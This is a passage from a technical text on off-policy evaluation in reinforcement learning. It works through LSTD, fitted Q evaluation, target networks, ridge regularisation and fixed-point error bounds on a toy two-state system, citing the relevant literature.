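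For example, take θ = 6 in the toy system, so that v̂ puts state 1 at 6 instead of 5, and let ω̂ be 20 per cent too high in both states. Reweighting the rewards with this ω̂ also gives 6. The average TD errors are 0.8 and −0.2, and the bias is

4/9 × 0.045 × 0.8 + 5/9 × 0.324 × (−0.2) = −0.02.

Dividing by 1 − γ gives −0.2, so the doubly robust estimate is 4.8. Combining two estimates that are each 20 per cent wrong has given one that is 4 per cent wrong. A good v̂ also reduces the noise. At θ = 5, every step with a non-zero ratio has δ = 0, so the estimate is exactly 5 on any log, whereas reweighting alone has a standard error of 0.9.

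The product helps only if both errors are moderate. Plain TD left θ about 565,000 away from 5 after a thousand expected updates. With the same ω̂, that value function would still leave the doubly robust estimate off by about 113,000.

The usual guarantees also assume that the density ratio is bounded. This is reasonable for a small, finite system, but Mehrabi and Wager show that it can fail even in a simple queue. If the target policy lets customers arrive faster, long queues become more common under π than in the log, and the ratio rises without limit as the queue gets longer. Suppose a single server is busy half the time under μ. In the standard model with random arrivals and service times, the mean square of the long-run ratio is finite if π keeps the server busy less than about 71 per cent of the time, and infinite otherwise.

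Their remedy is to truncate ω̂ at a ceiling that depends on the amount of data. If the true ratio has a finite mean square, the truncated estimator's error still shrinks as 1/√T over T recorded steps, as it would with a bounded ratio. If not, the estimator still converges, but at a slower rate set by how often extreme ratios occur. No estimator can achieve a better worst-case rate than this over the class of systems they study. These results require known action probabilities, bounded importance ratios for actions, and reasonably accurate initial estimates v̂ and ω̂, learned from separate data. In their simulations, truncation was crucial when the density ratio was occasionally large.

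## Solving for the answer in batch: LSTD, fitted Q evaluation and target networks

TD(0) and its gradient-corrected and emphatic variants approach the TD fixed point through many small updates. That suits a system that learns as it acts and can't store its past. In off-policy evaluation, the log is usually complete before the analysis begins, so an analyst can estimate A and b by averaging over the whole log and then solve Aθ = b directly. This requires no step size, and the signs of A's eigenvalues don't matter as long as A is invertible.

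### Least-squares TD

*Least-squares TD* (LSTD) computes two averages over the recorded steps,

Â = average of ρφ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ and b̂ = average of ρrφ,

and returns θ = Â⁻¹b̂. In the toy system at p = 0.8, the expected values are A = −0.133 and b = −0.667, and dividing one by the other gives exactly 5. The minus sign that drives TD(0) away from the answer cancels in the division.

LSTD also gives θ = 5 when A and b are estimated from a log. With 444 departures from state 1 and 111 Stays in a thousand steps, Â is −0.1332 and b̂ is −0.666, so b̂/Â is 5. The estimate is exact because θ = 5 makes the TD error zero on every step with a non-zero importance ratio, which leaves no noise to average out. If the rewards were noisy, LSTD would divide any error in b̂ by A. An error of 0.1 would move θ by 0.75 at p = 0.8 and by 3.9 at p = 0.55, where A is only −0.026.

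Sutton and colleagues describe LSTD as having always been relatively robust to off-policy data. Its drawback is that with K features, the memory and the work per step grow as K², compared with K for TD(0), because each recorded step adds to every entry of Â. That is a serious burden for a model as large as the Go program's, but a modern computer can easily handle a few hundred features. At that size, there seems to be little reason to prefer small updates for a log that never changes.

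*LSTDQ* is the version for action values. It gives features to state-action pairs and replaces φ′ with the average features of the next state's actions under the target policy:

Â = average of φ(s,a)(φ(s,a) − γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′)φ(s′,a′))ᵀ.

The action is now part of the input, so the method needs neither the ratio ρ nor knowledge of μ. In the toy system, Return from state 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if the target policy takes over afterwards. Features of 1 for state 1, 2 for Stay and 0.9 for Return therefore represent all three action values exactly at θ = 5. At p = 0.8, these features give A = −0.311 and b = −1.556, and the solution is again θ = 5.

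### When the equation has no unique answer

At p = 1/2 the log covers the three state-action pairs equally, but with state features A and b are both 0, so LSTD has no unique solution. Switching to LSTDQ only changes the value of p at which A is 0. With the action features above, A is −0.133 at p = 1/2 but 0 at p = 1/3.

More data can't help at p = 1/2. Suppose every reward in the toy system were 0, so that the correct weight was 0 instead of 5. A and b would still both be 0, and Σ would still be 3. An estimator that uses only these averages must therefore give the same answer for both systems and be wrong about at least one. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove more generally that if A is not invertible, no method from a broad class that relies on low-order averages of features and rewards can solve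 the problem, even with infinite data and a value function that the features represent exactly.

The result doesn't apply to every method. An analyst who looked at the rewards state by state would see that the two systems differ, and LSTD with a separate weight for each state would give the right values for both. The failure comes from reducing the log to averages over a single shared feature.

### Fitted Q evaluation

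LSTD requires a linear model. *Fitted Q evaluation* works with any regression method, including neural networks. It starts from an arbitrary estimate f₀ of the action values. In round k, it computes a target for each recorded step from the previous estimate,

r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′)fₖ₋₁(s′,a′),

and then fits fₖ to these targets by ordinary regression, as if they were observed outcomes. Like LSTDQ, it doesn't need μ.

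*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses fitted Q evaluation to help design policies for collecting less noisy data, credits the method to Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) and warns that value-based methods of this kind are prone to overestimation and approximation bias. *DT²* (2026), a paper on training simulators to support decisions, relies quite heavily on the method's estimates. It fits a separate network with two hidden layers of 256 units for each candidate policy and uses the resulting ranking as a stand-in for the true ranking.

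With linear features, each round has a closed form:

θₖ₊₁ = Σ⁻¹(b + (Σ − A)θₖ).

The toy system's features belong to states, so each regression weights the recorded steps by ρ. If θ starts at 6, the targets are −4 + 0.9 × 12 = 6.8 for state 1 and 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 for state 2. No multiple of (1, 2) matches both targets, and the best fit, with the states weighted 4/9 and 5/9, is θ = 6.05. The correct θ is 5, so the error has grown from 1 to 1.05, and it grows by the same factor in every later round. Starting from θ = 0, a hundred rounds give θ = −652 and a predicted value of about −1,305 for state 2, whose true value is 10. With the action features from the LSTDQ example, the error grows by a factor of about 1.25 per round.

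*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, stresses that the usual assumptions give little protection. Fitted Q evaluation can diverge even with one feature, infinite data, exact optimisation and realizability, meaning that the feature can represent the value function perfectly. A sufficient condition is Bellman completeness, which requires the targets computed from any representable function to be representable too. In the toy system, the targets are representable only at the answer, θ = 5, so completeness fails. If each state had its own weight, every set of targets would fit exactly, and each round would multiply the largest error by at most 0.9.

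Adding features can break completeness, because a richer model also has more functions whose targets it must be able to represent. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) avoids the assumption by weighting each regression by the density ratio, so that each state counts in proportion to how often the target policy would visit it. With the toy system's discounted occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9 as weights, the factor multiplying the error each round falls from 1.05 to 0.92, and the error halves about every nine rounds. However, the analyst must first estimate the density ratio, which has its own difficulties.

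### Why LSTD succeeds where fitted Q evaluation diverges

The two methods look for the same answer. If fitted Q evaluation starts from θ = 0, its result after T + 1 rounds is a sum of T + 1 terms:

Σ⁻¹b + HΣ⁻¹b + H²Σ⁻¹b + … + HᵀΣ⁻¹b, where H = I − Σ⁻¹A

(the T in the last term is a power, not a transpose). Perdomo and colleagues build their analysis on this sum. In the toy system, Σ⁻¹b = −0.25 and H = 1.05, so the sum is

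−0.25 × (1 + 1.05 + 1.05² + …),

which runs off to minus infinity. LSTD in effect uses the formula for the sum of a geometric series, −0.25/(1 − 1.05), and gets 5. The formula gives the right answer to the original equation even though the series has no finite sum.

Fitted Q evaluation therefore needs every eigenvalue of H to be smaller than 1 in absolute value, whereas LSTD only needs none of them to equal 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD's condition is strictly weaker. They also show that the stronger condition holds where earlier work had proved that fitted Q evaluation succeeds, under Bellman completeness or small distribution shift. When the stronger condition fails, sampling noise also grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

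### Target networks

In deep learning, people usually stop each regression before it converges. They compute the targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the *target network*, while training the main network with ordinary gradient steps. After k steps, they copy the main network's weights into the target network and continue. *DT²* uses this scheme and copies the weights every five passes through the data.

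Write θ̄ for the frozen weights. In the linear case, each expected step is

θ ← θ + α(b + (Σ − A)θ̄ − Σθ).

If k = 1, then θ̄ = θ at every step and this is the TD(0) update. As k grows, θ has time to reach the regression solution before the targets change, and the method approaches fitted Q evaluation. (A common variant moves the target weights a small fraction of the way towards the main weights at every step instead of copying them every k steps.)

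For the toy system, both ends of this range diverge at p = 0.8, and so does everything in between:

| Method, α = 0.1 | Factor on the error per copy or round | Gradient steps for the error to double |
|---|---|---|
| TD(0), k = 1 | 1.013 | 52 |
| Target network, k = 5 | 1.039 | 90 |
| Target network, k = 20 | 1.050 | 285 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 1.050 | 14 full regressions |

A longer freeze makes the divergence slower per gradient step but doesn't stop it. With k = 100, the error would take about 1,400 steps to double, so the training curve of a run that ended before then might look stable.

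### One equation, several preconditioners

The usual account of these methods is that they differ in how far they move towards each set of targets: one step for TD(0), k steps with a target network, and all the way for fitted Q evaluation. It suggests that a problem on which TD converges should be safe for the others. Wu and colleagues show that this is wrong. They write all three methods as

θ ← θ + M(b − Aθ),

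where M is a *preconditioner*, a matrix that changes the path to a solution without changing the equation. For TD(0), M is αI. For fitted Q evaluation it is Σ⁻¹. For a target network it is the finite sum

M = α[I + (I − αΣ) + (I − αΣ)² + … + (I − αΣ)ᵏ⁻¹],

which equals αI at k = 1 and approaches Σ⁻¹ as k grows, provided that α is small enough and no feature is redundant. LSTD fits the same pattern with M = A⁻¹, which takes any starting point to the solution in one step.

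Each round multiplies the error by I − MA, so this matrix determines whether a method converges. Wu and colleagues' necessary and sufficient conditions are that Aθ = b has a solution and that the powers of I − MA converge. If A is invertible, the second condition means that every eigenvalue of I − MA is smaller than 1 in absolute value. For TD(0), this reduces to the requirement that the eigenvalues of A have positive real parts and that α is small enough. An analyst can estimate A and Σ from the log and check these conditions before running anything, at least when the number of features is moderate.

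TD and fitted Q evaluation converge under different conditions. Wu and colleagues give two small examples, each with three state-action pairs, two features and γ = 0.8. In the first, A has eigenvalues 0.094 and 0.010, so TD converges for small α. But the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value is about −1.011, so fitted Q evaluation diverges. Because this eigenvalue is negative, the full regression overshoots, and the error changes sign and grows by about 1 per cent in every round. Moving only halfway to each new fit would make it converge.

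In the second example, the eigenvalues of A are −0.00056 ± 0.025i. The real part is just below zero, so TD's error spirals outwards for any step size, though very slowly. At α = 0.1, the error would take nearly 12,000 steps to double. Fitted Q evaluation converges on the same problem because the largest eigenvalue of H is 0.946.

If TD is stable, then learning with a target network also converges for any finite k, but only for α below a limit that depends on k and can shrink to zero as k grows. If A is invertible and fitted Q evaluation converges, then for any α below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, freezing the target network for long enough makes learning converge. This partly supports the common belief that target networks stabilise learning, since they do so when fitted Q evaluation would have converged anyway.

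Wu and colleagues also identify a class of problems where TD and fitted Q evaluation either both succeed or both fail. In this class, A has no positive off-diagonal entries, Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹(Σ − A) have no negative entries, and Aθ = b has a solution whatever the rewards. The toy system belongs to this class at every p except 1/2, which is why switching from one method to the other never fixes a failure.

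Their warning that a longer freeze can make a target network more divergent when some features are redundant seems too strong. They argue that M then grows without limit in the redundant directions. But b − Aθ is always a weighted sum of feature vectors from the log, which has no component in those directions, so the growing part of M multiplies zero. If the toy system's feature appeared twice, for example, the factor on its error would still level off at 1.05. Their argument may be stronger for neural networks, whose features change during training.

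### Ridge regularisation

An estimated Â can be close to singular, so in practice LSTD usually adds a small constant η to its diagonal and solves

(A + ηI)θ = b.

The same change to TD(0) subtracts αηθ from every update, which practitioners call weight decay. In ordinary regression, a small *ridge* penalty like this is harmless. The matrix there, Σ, has no negative eigenvalues, so adding ηI moves it further from singularity and shrinks the weights steadily towards zero.

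A can have negative eigenvalues, and then a small η moves it *towards* singularity. At p = 0.8 the effect on the toy system is dramatic:

| η | A + η | θ | Predicted value of state 2 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.133 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | −0.083 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.1 | −0.033 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.133… | 0 | none | none |
| 0.2 | +0.067 | −10 | −20 |
| 0.3 | +0.167 | −4 | −8 |
| 1 | +0.867 | −0.77 | −1.5 |

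As the ridge penalty η increases, the answer first quadruples, then becomes infinite, then changes sign. Ridge stops TD from diverging on this system only when η exceeds 0.133. Above that value, every answer is negative and so further from the truth than a guess of zero.

Manek and Kolter, in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (2022), show that such behaviour also occurs with more than one feature. Their example has three states, γ = 0.99 and two features that represent the true values almost perfectly. When the data is distributed (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) over the states, A + ηI becomes singular at η ≈ 0.063, and the error grows without bound as η approaches that value. They also find a data distribution for which no value of η gives a better answer than predicting zero everywhere, and they call such models *vacuous*.

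A common precaution is to choose η large enough that A + ηI is positive definite. Manek and Kolter show that this can turn a good model into a vacuous one, as it does in the toy system. They also found three data distributions for the same system where no single η gave a useful answer on all three, so an analyst cannot choose a safe value in advance.

They also found that COF-PAC, an algorithm that learns emphatic weights alongside the value function and regularises both, can converge to the right answer without regularisation but to an arbitrarily bad one with it. In their example, this happened at a penalty of only 0.0002 and under a mild shift, with a data distribution of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) against an on-policy distribution of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). When they trained 100 small neural networks on a nine-state version of the problem, the error at one off-policy distribution rose around η = 0.001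 and then fell again, though much less sharply than in the linear case.

Manek and Kolter still consider ridge a reasonable method for analysts who check for these failures, and they suggest trying values of η across several orders of magnitude. Analysts can't measure the true error from a fixed log, but they can see how much the answer changes with η. If the same data gives answers of 5, 8, 20 and −4, something is clearly wrong, although the analyst still can't tell which of the four is correct.

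LASSO-TD uses a different penalty, on the absolute size of the weights in each regression, to set most of them to zero. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) shows that on a two-state off-policy problem with γ above 5/6, LASSO-TD can have more than one solution. The toy system also has more than one. With a penalty of |θ| added to half the squared error, its solutions at p = 0.8 are −2.5, 0 and 12.5. The 2012 paper proposes D-LSTD instead, which finds the smallest weights that keep every component of b − Aθ within a chosen tolerance. On the toy system, a tolerance of 0.4 gives θ = 2, and as the tolerance rises from 0 to 0.667 the answer falls smoothly from 5 to 0, which is the kind of bias people expect from regularisation.

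### Regularised target networks

Combining ridge regularisation with a target network can guarantee convergence. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) update the target weights much more slowly than the main weights, so the main weights always nearly solve a ridge regression with fixed targets. If successive regressions bring any two sets of target weights closer together, the process has a single limit. They prove that both the main and target weights converge with probability 1 to the solution of (A + ηI)θ = b, which is the regularised LSTD solution, using computation per step proportional to K instead of K². They prove similar results for average rewards and for Q-learning.

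The theorem keeps the target weights inside a large ball and requires the features not to be too large relative to η:

‖Φ‖ < 2√η / (γ‖P‖),

with the right-hand side reduced slightly for a safety margin. Here ‖Φ‖ is the largest factor by which the features can stretch a weight vector. ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which one step of the target policy can increase the root-mean-square size of a function, measured on the logged states.

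Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for action values and say that it carries over to state values with importance ratios. In the toy system, ‖Φ‖ = 2.24 and ‖P‖ = 1.34, so η must exceed 1.82. The limit guaranteed for state 2 then lies between about −0.8 and 0, depending on η, although the true value is 10. Rescaling the features can easily satisfy the condition, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it doesn't improve the answer. Halving the features also makes a given η four times as strong relative to A, so the predicted values at the edge of the guarantee stay the same.

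They also bound the distance between the regularised answer and the true values. This is an advance over plain TD, whose fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the true values off-policy, as Kolter showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011). But when Manek and Kolter applied the bound to their own counterexample, it was about 2,000 times as large as the error from predicting zero everywhere. On a second example it was still 8 times as large. The bound is correct, but on problems like these it is too loose for an analyst to judge whether the estimate is useful.

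Later work has mostly extended the convergence guarantees. In *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, Yang, Lim and Lee (2026) combine ridge regularization with target weights that stay frozen for a period. They prove convergence rates for Q-learning with linear features, both for independent samples and for data from a single trajectory, without Zhang and colleagues' projections onto a ball. They also argue that the regularization and the frozen targets are both necessary, and give examples in which the algorithm fails without one or the other.

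That argument concerns Q-learning, where the targets involve a maximum over actions. For evaluating a fixed policy with linear features, ridge alone is enough to stop the divergence, since a large enough η gives every eigenvalue of A + ηI a positive real part. Yang and colleagues require η to be large enough that the regularised fit, combined with one discounted step of the system, always shrinks the largest prediction error. For the fixed target policy in the toy system, their guarantee therefore covers only η above 0.133, where the limit always has the wrong sign.

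## How far the limit can be from the true value

A method that is certain to converge can still give a bad answer. Ridge regularisation led to bad answers by changing the equation Aθ = b, but the solution of the unchanged equation can also be far from the true values when the features can't represent them exactly. LSTD, GTD2 and TDC are all designed to find that solution, and TD(0) converges to it when stable. Switching between these methods doesn't reduce this error, and neither does collecting more data under the same behaviour policy.

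The problem has not appeared in the toy system so far because θ = 5 fits both states. Suppose that leaving state 1 now gives a reward of −4 + ε, where ε is small. The true values become 5 + ε and 10, which no multiple of (1, 2) can match. The *best fit*, the weight with the smallest mean squared error over the logged states, is 5 + εp/(4 + p). The extra reward adds εp/(1 + p) to b, so the TD fixed point, b/A, becomes 5 + εp/(0.4 − 0.8p).

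| p | Best fit | TD fixed point | Error of TD fixed point ÷ error of best fit | TD(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 + 0.02ε | 5 + 0.31ε | 2.1 | stable |
| 0.48 | 5 + 0.11ε | 5 + 30ε | 97 | stable |
| 0.5 | 5 + 0.11ε | none | infinite | no fixed point |
| 0.52 | 5 + 0.12ε | 5 − 32.5ε | 102 | diverges |
| 0.8 | 5 + 0.17ε | 5 − 3.3ε | 9.4 | diverges |

Errors are root-mean-square, with each state weighted by its share of the log. At p = 0.48, TD(0) is stable, but with ε = 0.1 it converges to θ = 8, which gives state 2 a value of 16 instead of 10. At p = 0.8, a higher reward in state 1 lowers the fixed point's predicted values for both states.

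### Why the error is limited on-policy

Write v for the true values, v̂ for the predictions at the TD fixed point, and Π for the projection that turns any list of values into its best fit. The true values satisfy v = r + γPv, and the fixed point satisfies v̂ = Π(r + γPv̂). Projecting the first equation and subtracting it from the second gives

v̂ − Πv = γΠP(v̂ − v).

On-policy, neither P nor Π can increase the root-mean-square size of a function, written ‖·‖. P replaces each state's value with an average over next states. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and on-policy the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. So ‖v̂ − Πv‖ is at most γ‖v̂ − v‖. The total error ‖v̂ − v‖ is at most ‖v̂ − Πv‖ plus the error of the best fit, and rearranging gives

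‖v̂ − v‖ ≤ ‖Πv − v‖ / (1 − γ).

This is Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound for TD(0), and at γ = 0.9 it allows an error up to 10 times the best achievable. A sharper bound follows because v̂ − Πv and Πv − v are perpendicular under the data-weighted inner product. Pythagoras' theorem can therefore replace the simple sum of their norms, which reduces the multiple to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3. At γ = 0.99, the two multiples are 100 and 7.1.

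For TD with eligibility traces, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's multiple is (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, it is 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. They took this as a strong hint that longer traces give more accurate limits, though many experiments had found that TD learns faster with λ below 1.

The guarantee covers only the states that the target policy keeps visiting. In the toy system, on-policy data come from state 2 alone, so the fixed point is θ = 5. The prediction is then exact for state 2 but off by ε for state 1.

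### No such multiple exists off-policy

With off-policy data, P can enlarge a function because it may move weight from states that are common in the log to states that are rare. At p = 0.8, one discounted step of the target policy followed by projection multiplies any representable function by 1.05, so the argument above doesn't apply, since it holds only when this factor is below 1.

Kolter showed that the error at the limit can be arbitrarily large even when the features can represent the true values almost exactly. His example has two states, and each step leads to either with probability ½. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so θ = 1 gives values within 0.001 of the true ones. On-policy, half the data come from each state, and the fixed point is θ = 0.998. If 70 per cent of the data come from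 the first state, TD(0) is still stable but converges to θ = 1.31. As that share approaches about 71 per cent, A approaches zero and the error grows without bound. Kolter concluded that convergence alone is not a good enough test of an off-policy method.

Kolter also found a condition that restores a bound on the error. If one undiscounted step of the target policy followed by projection never enlarges a representable function, the error is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the error of the best fit. κ measures how far the distribution of states in the data is from the on-policy distribution, and equals 1 when they match. An analyst can estimate from the log whether the condition holds and, if it fails, reweight the records just enough to make it hold. In his example, the condition allows the first state to make up at most about 51 per cent of the data. In his simulations, reweighting improved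 significantly on ordinary off-policy TD, but how much to let the weights vary remained an open problem.

The condition can be very strict. In the toy system, it fails whenever state 1 has any weight, even though the TD fixed point is reasonably accurate at p = 0.1. Emphatic TD also changes the equation by reweighting the states. At p = 0.8, its fixed point is 5 + 0.13ε, which is close to the best fit.

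### The fixed point as an oblique projection

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, gave a geometric explanation. Since r = (I − γP)v, the equation Aθ = b is the same as

ΦᵀD(I − γP)(v − v̂) = 0.

The fixed point is a projection of the true values onto the representable ones, but the projection is generally *oblique*, so the fixed point is generally not the representable value function closest to the true one.

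Each pair of values in the toy system is a point in the plane, with the value of state 1 on the horizontal axis and the value of state 2 on the vertical axis. The representable predictions form a line through the origin with slope 2. TD moves the true point (5 + ε, 10) to that line along a path with slope p/(0.9p − 0.2). This slope is 1.54 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.52 it is 1.94, so the path is nearly parallel to the line and meets it far from the true point. At p = ½ the slope is 2, so the path is parallel to the line and never meets it.

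If the true values are on the line, every projection leaves them unchanged, which is why changing p never moved the fixed point away from 5 in the original system. Otherwise, the worst-case error multiple is the norm of the oblique projection, and with two states and one feature this multiple is the same for all rewards. Scherrer's example uses the toy system's target policy and features and weights the two states equally, which is the limit of the toy log as p approaches 1. In that example, the multiple becomes infinite at γ = 5/6.

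### The best factor any estimator can achieve

In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) asked to what extent a better estimator could avoid these errors. They assumed infinite data, which removes sampling error, and looked for the smallest achievable *approximation factor*, the estimator's error divided by that of the best linear fit.

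How far the limit can be from the true value depends on how one measures the error, whether every state appears in the log, and whether the records identify each state or show only its features (*aliasing*).

| Log | Data-weighted root-mean-square error | Largest error in any state |
|---|---|---|
| Some states may be missing, with or without aliasing | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖/σ)²), by LSTD | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min(A), by LSTD |
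| Every state appears, with aliasing | √(1 + (γ‖ΠP‖/σ)²), by LSTD | 2/(1 − γ), by a model of the distinct feature lists |
| Every state appears, no aliasing | 1, by a model of the states | 1, by a model of the states |

The LSTD factors are optimal up to a constant, mainly in the cases where they are large. ‖ΠP‖ is the largest factor by which one step of the target policy followed by projection can enlarge any function, representable or not. σ is the smallest singular value of the *normalised TD matrix*, Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), which is the smallest factor by which that matrix can scale a vector. With one feature, σ is |A|/Σ, which equals 0.05 in the toy system at p = 0.8. σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A itself, and the bounds that use it assume feature vectors of length at most 1.

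LSTD's factor comes from an exact formula for its distance from the best fit:

θ_best − θ_TD = γA⁻¹ΦᵀDP(v − Πv).

The misfit v − Πv has an average product of zero with the features over the log. After one step of the target policy, that average can become nonzero, and LSTD then divides it by A. In the toy system at p = 0.8, the misfit is 0.83ε in state 1 and −0.33ε in state 2. Both states lead to state 2, so after one step the misfit is −0.33ε from either state. Its average product with the features is then −0.52ε, and multiplying by 0.9/(−0.133) gives 3.5ε, the gap between 5 + 0.17ε and 5 − 3.3ε.

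The bound in the table is 23 for this case, and the actual factor is 9.4. Amortila and colleagues also allow I − γP in place of γP but expect only a limited improvement. Here the substitution lowers the bound substantially, to 9.5.

Their lower bound under aliasing uses two systems whose logs are indistinguishable. Each system has two states, which both have a feature value of 1 and each supply half of the records. In the first system, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, where the reward is 0 from then on. The second system has the same transitions, but each state gives a reward of 1 half the time. If the records contain only features and rewards, independent draws from the two systems have the same distribution. With γ = 0.9, both states in the second system have a value of 5 and the features fit exactly, so an estimator must return 5 to keep the ratio of its error to the best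 fit's error finite. In the first system, the true values are 1 and 0, and an estimate of 5 has about nine times the error of the best fit.

Knowing which state is which doesn't help if the data omit some states. Amortila and colleagues constructed five-state systems in which two states with unknown rewards never appear in the data. The log is consistent with infinitely many value functions that the features fit exactly, and no estimator has a finite factor across all of them. In these systems A is 0, so a singular A can mean that the data are inadequate for every method, not just LSTD. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) contains the only earlier proof that LSTD is optimal, which covers on-policy data with far fewer samples than states.

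The toy system is in the bottom row of the table. Its log identifies both states, so estimating a separate value for each would give exactly 5 + ε and 10, and LSTD's error there is avoidable. The model of distinct feature lists also solves Kolter's example, because his two states have different features. However, such models need enough data on each state or feature list. With dozens of continuous measurements per patient, hardly any list would occur twice, and analysts would need a linear fit or something similar.

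### Minimising the Bellman error instead

Minimising the Bellman error also gives an oblique projection, but its direction never becomes parallel to the representable functions. In the toy system, the result is 5 − 1.16ε at p = 0.8 and 5 − 1.12ε at p = 0.52. The errors are 3.7 and 4.0 times that of the best fit, compared with 9.4 and 102 times for the TD fixed point. At p = 0.1, however, the TD fixed point is more accurate, with an error 2.1 times that of the best fit, compared with 5.2 times for the Bellman error solution.

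Scherrer's guarantee for this approach is that any prediction's root-mean-square error is at most √c/(1 − γ) times the square root of its Bellman error, where c is the largest ratio of a transition probability to the fraction of the data in the state it leads to. At p = 0.8, c is 1.8, the bound is 2.41ε, and the actual error is 2.25ε. TD has no similar guarantee because it removes only the representable part of the Bellman error. At its fixed point, the projected Bellman error is zero, but the square root of the full Bellman error is 1.22ε, compared with a minimum of 0.18ε.

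Minimising the Bellman error also has the bias from the earlier example with states A, B and C. When two states share the same features, it can distort the values of the states they lead to, while TD gets those values right. In Scherrer's simulations, the TD solution was usually slightly better than the one that minimises the Bellman error, but it was occasionally so bad that it was worse on average. In off-policy evaluation, a decision to deploy a policy may depend on one estimate, so I would give those occasional failures more weight than the usual small advantage.

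### Checking a log for the danger

An analyst can compute σ from the log if the number of features is moderate. On-policy, σ is never below 1 − γ, because neither P nor Π can increase a vector's norm, so a value well below that is a warning that the limit may be far from the true value. In the toy system, 1 − γ is 0.1, and σ is 0.05 at p = 0.8 and 0.0035 at p = 0.52. σ also appears in Perdomo and colleagues' bound on LSTD's sampling error.

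The smallest singular value of A without normalisation is a poor substitute. As Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out, it changes when the analyst merely rescales the features. Multiplying the toy feature by 10 multiplies A by 100. It also ignores where the target policy starts. They propose the coverage parameter

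C = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀,

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start. For a start in state 1, C is 1.5 at p = 0.8 and 268 at p = 0.52.

C was developed for sampling error when the features fit exactly, but it also bounds the effect of a misfit. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the formula for θ_best − θ_TD shows that LSTD's starting value differs from the best fit's by at most √C/(1 − γ) times ‖γP(v − Πv)‖. At p = 0.8 this bound is 3.7ε, and the actual difference is 3.5ε.

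These numbers have to come from estimates of A, which are least reliable when A is close to zero. At p = 0.52, estimating A = −0.011 from a thousand-step log gives a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to determine the sign of A.

A small σ can magnify both sampling error and any misfit in the features, so it is also worth testing whether the features fit. One test is to change the weights on the records and solve again. If the features fit, the answer should change only by sampling error. In the toy system with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.8, LSTD gives θ = 4.67, but doubling the weight on steps from state 2 gives 5.5. Another test is to average the ratio-weighted TD errors, ρδ, within separate groups of states. At θ = 4.67 the averages are −0.17 in state 1 and +0.07 in state 2, and both would be zero if the features fit. Neither test can detect a misfit in states that are missing from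 the log.

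## How the error shrinks with the amount of data

When the features can represent the true values, the TD fixed point gives those values, and the only remaining error comes from estimating A and b from a finite log. A *finite-sample bound* gives an upper limit on that error for a log of a given size. Convergence theorems don't provide such a limit, and they hold even for step sizes that make GTD2 too slow to be useful.

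### Reading a finite-sample bound

Most bounds of this kind have the same shape. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ constant × V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C log(1/δ)/n).

In this section, δ is the failure probability, not the TD error, and n is the number of recorded transitions. V_max is the largest value any policy could have, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Rewards in the toy system are at most 4 in absolute value, so V_max is 40.

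Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, dividing it by 10 takes 100 times as much data. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as much, because the data needed is proportional to log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 6.9.

The *horizon factor* 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears because an error at one step carries through all of them. V_max also contains this factor. If C stays the same, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by 100 to keep the error at a given fraction of V_max, and by 10,000 to keep it at a given absolute size.

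The remaining parameter, the coverage parameter C, accounts for distribution shift. The bounds differ mostly in how they define C.

### Four measures of coverage

The crudest measure of distribution shift is the largest value of the density ratio. The whole bound then depends on the worst-covered state, even if the target policy rarely visits it. The mean square of the ratio is a finer measure because it weights each state by how often it occurs in the data.

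Both measures treat states as unrelated, although shared features let records from one state inform predictions about another. *Linear coverage* uses these shared features. It is defined as φ_πᵀΣ⁻¹φ_π, where φ_π is the average feature vector over the target policy's discounted occupancy, and it is large only when φ_π points in a direction in which the logged features barely vary. Bounds that use linear coverage generally assume Bellman completeness.

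The finest of the four is the C from the previous section, (1 − γ)²φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀, with φ₀ the average features at the start. Amortila and colleagues call it *feature-dynamics coverage*. It needs realizability and an invertible A, but not Bellman completeness. For the toy system, starting in state 1, the four measures are:

| p | Largest density ratio | Mean square of the ratio | Linear coverage | Feature-dynamics coverage, C |
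|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.20 | infinite |
| 0.52 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 268 |
| 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

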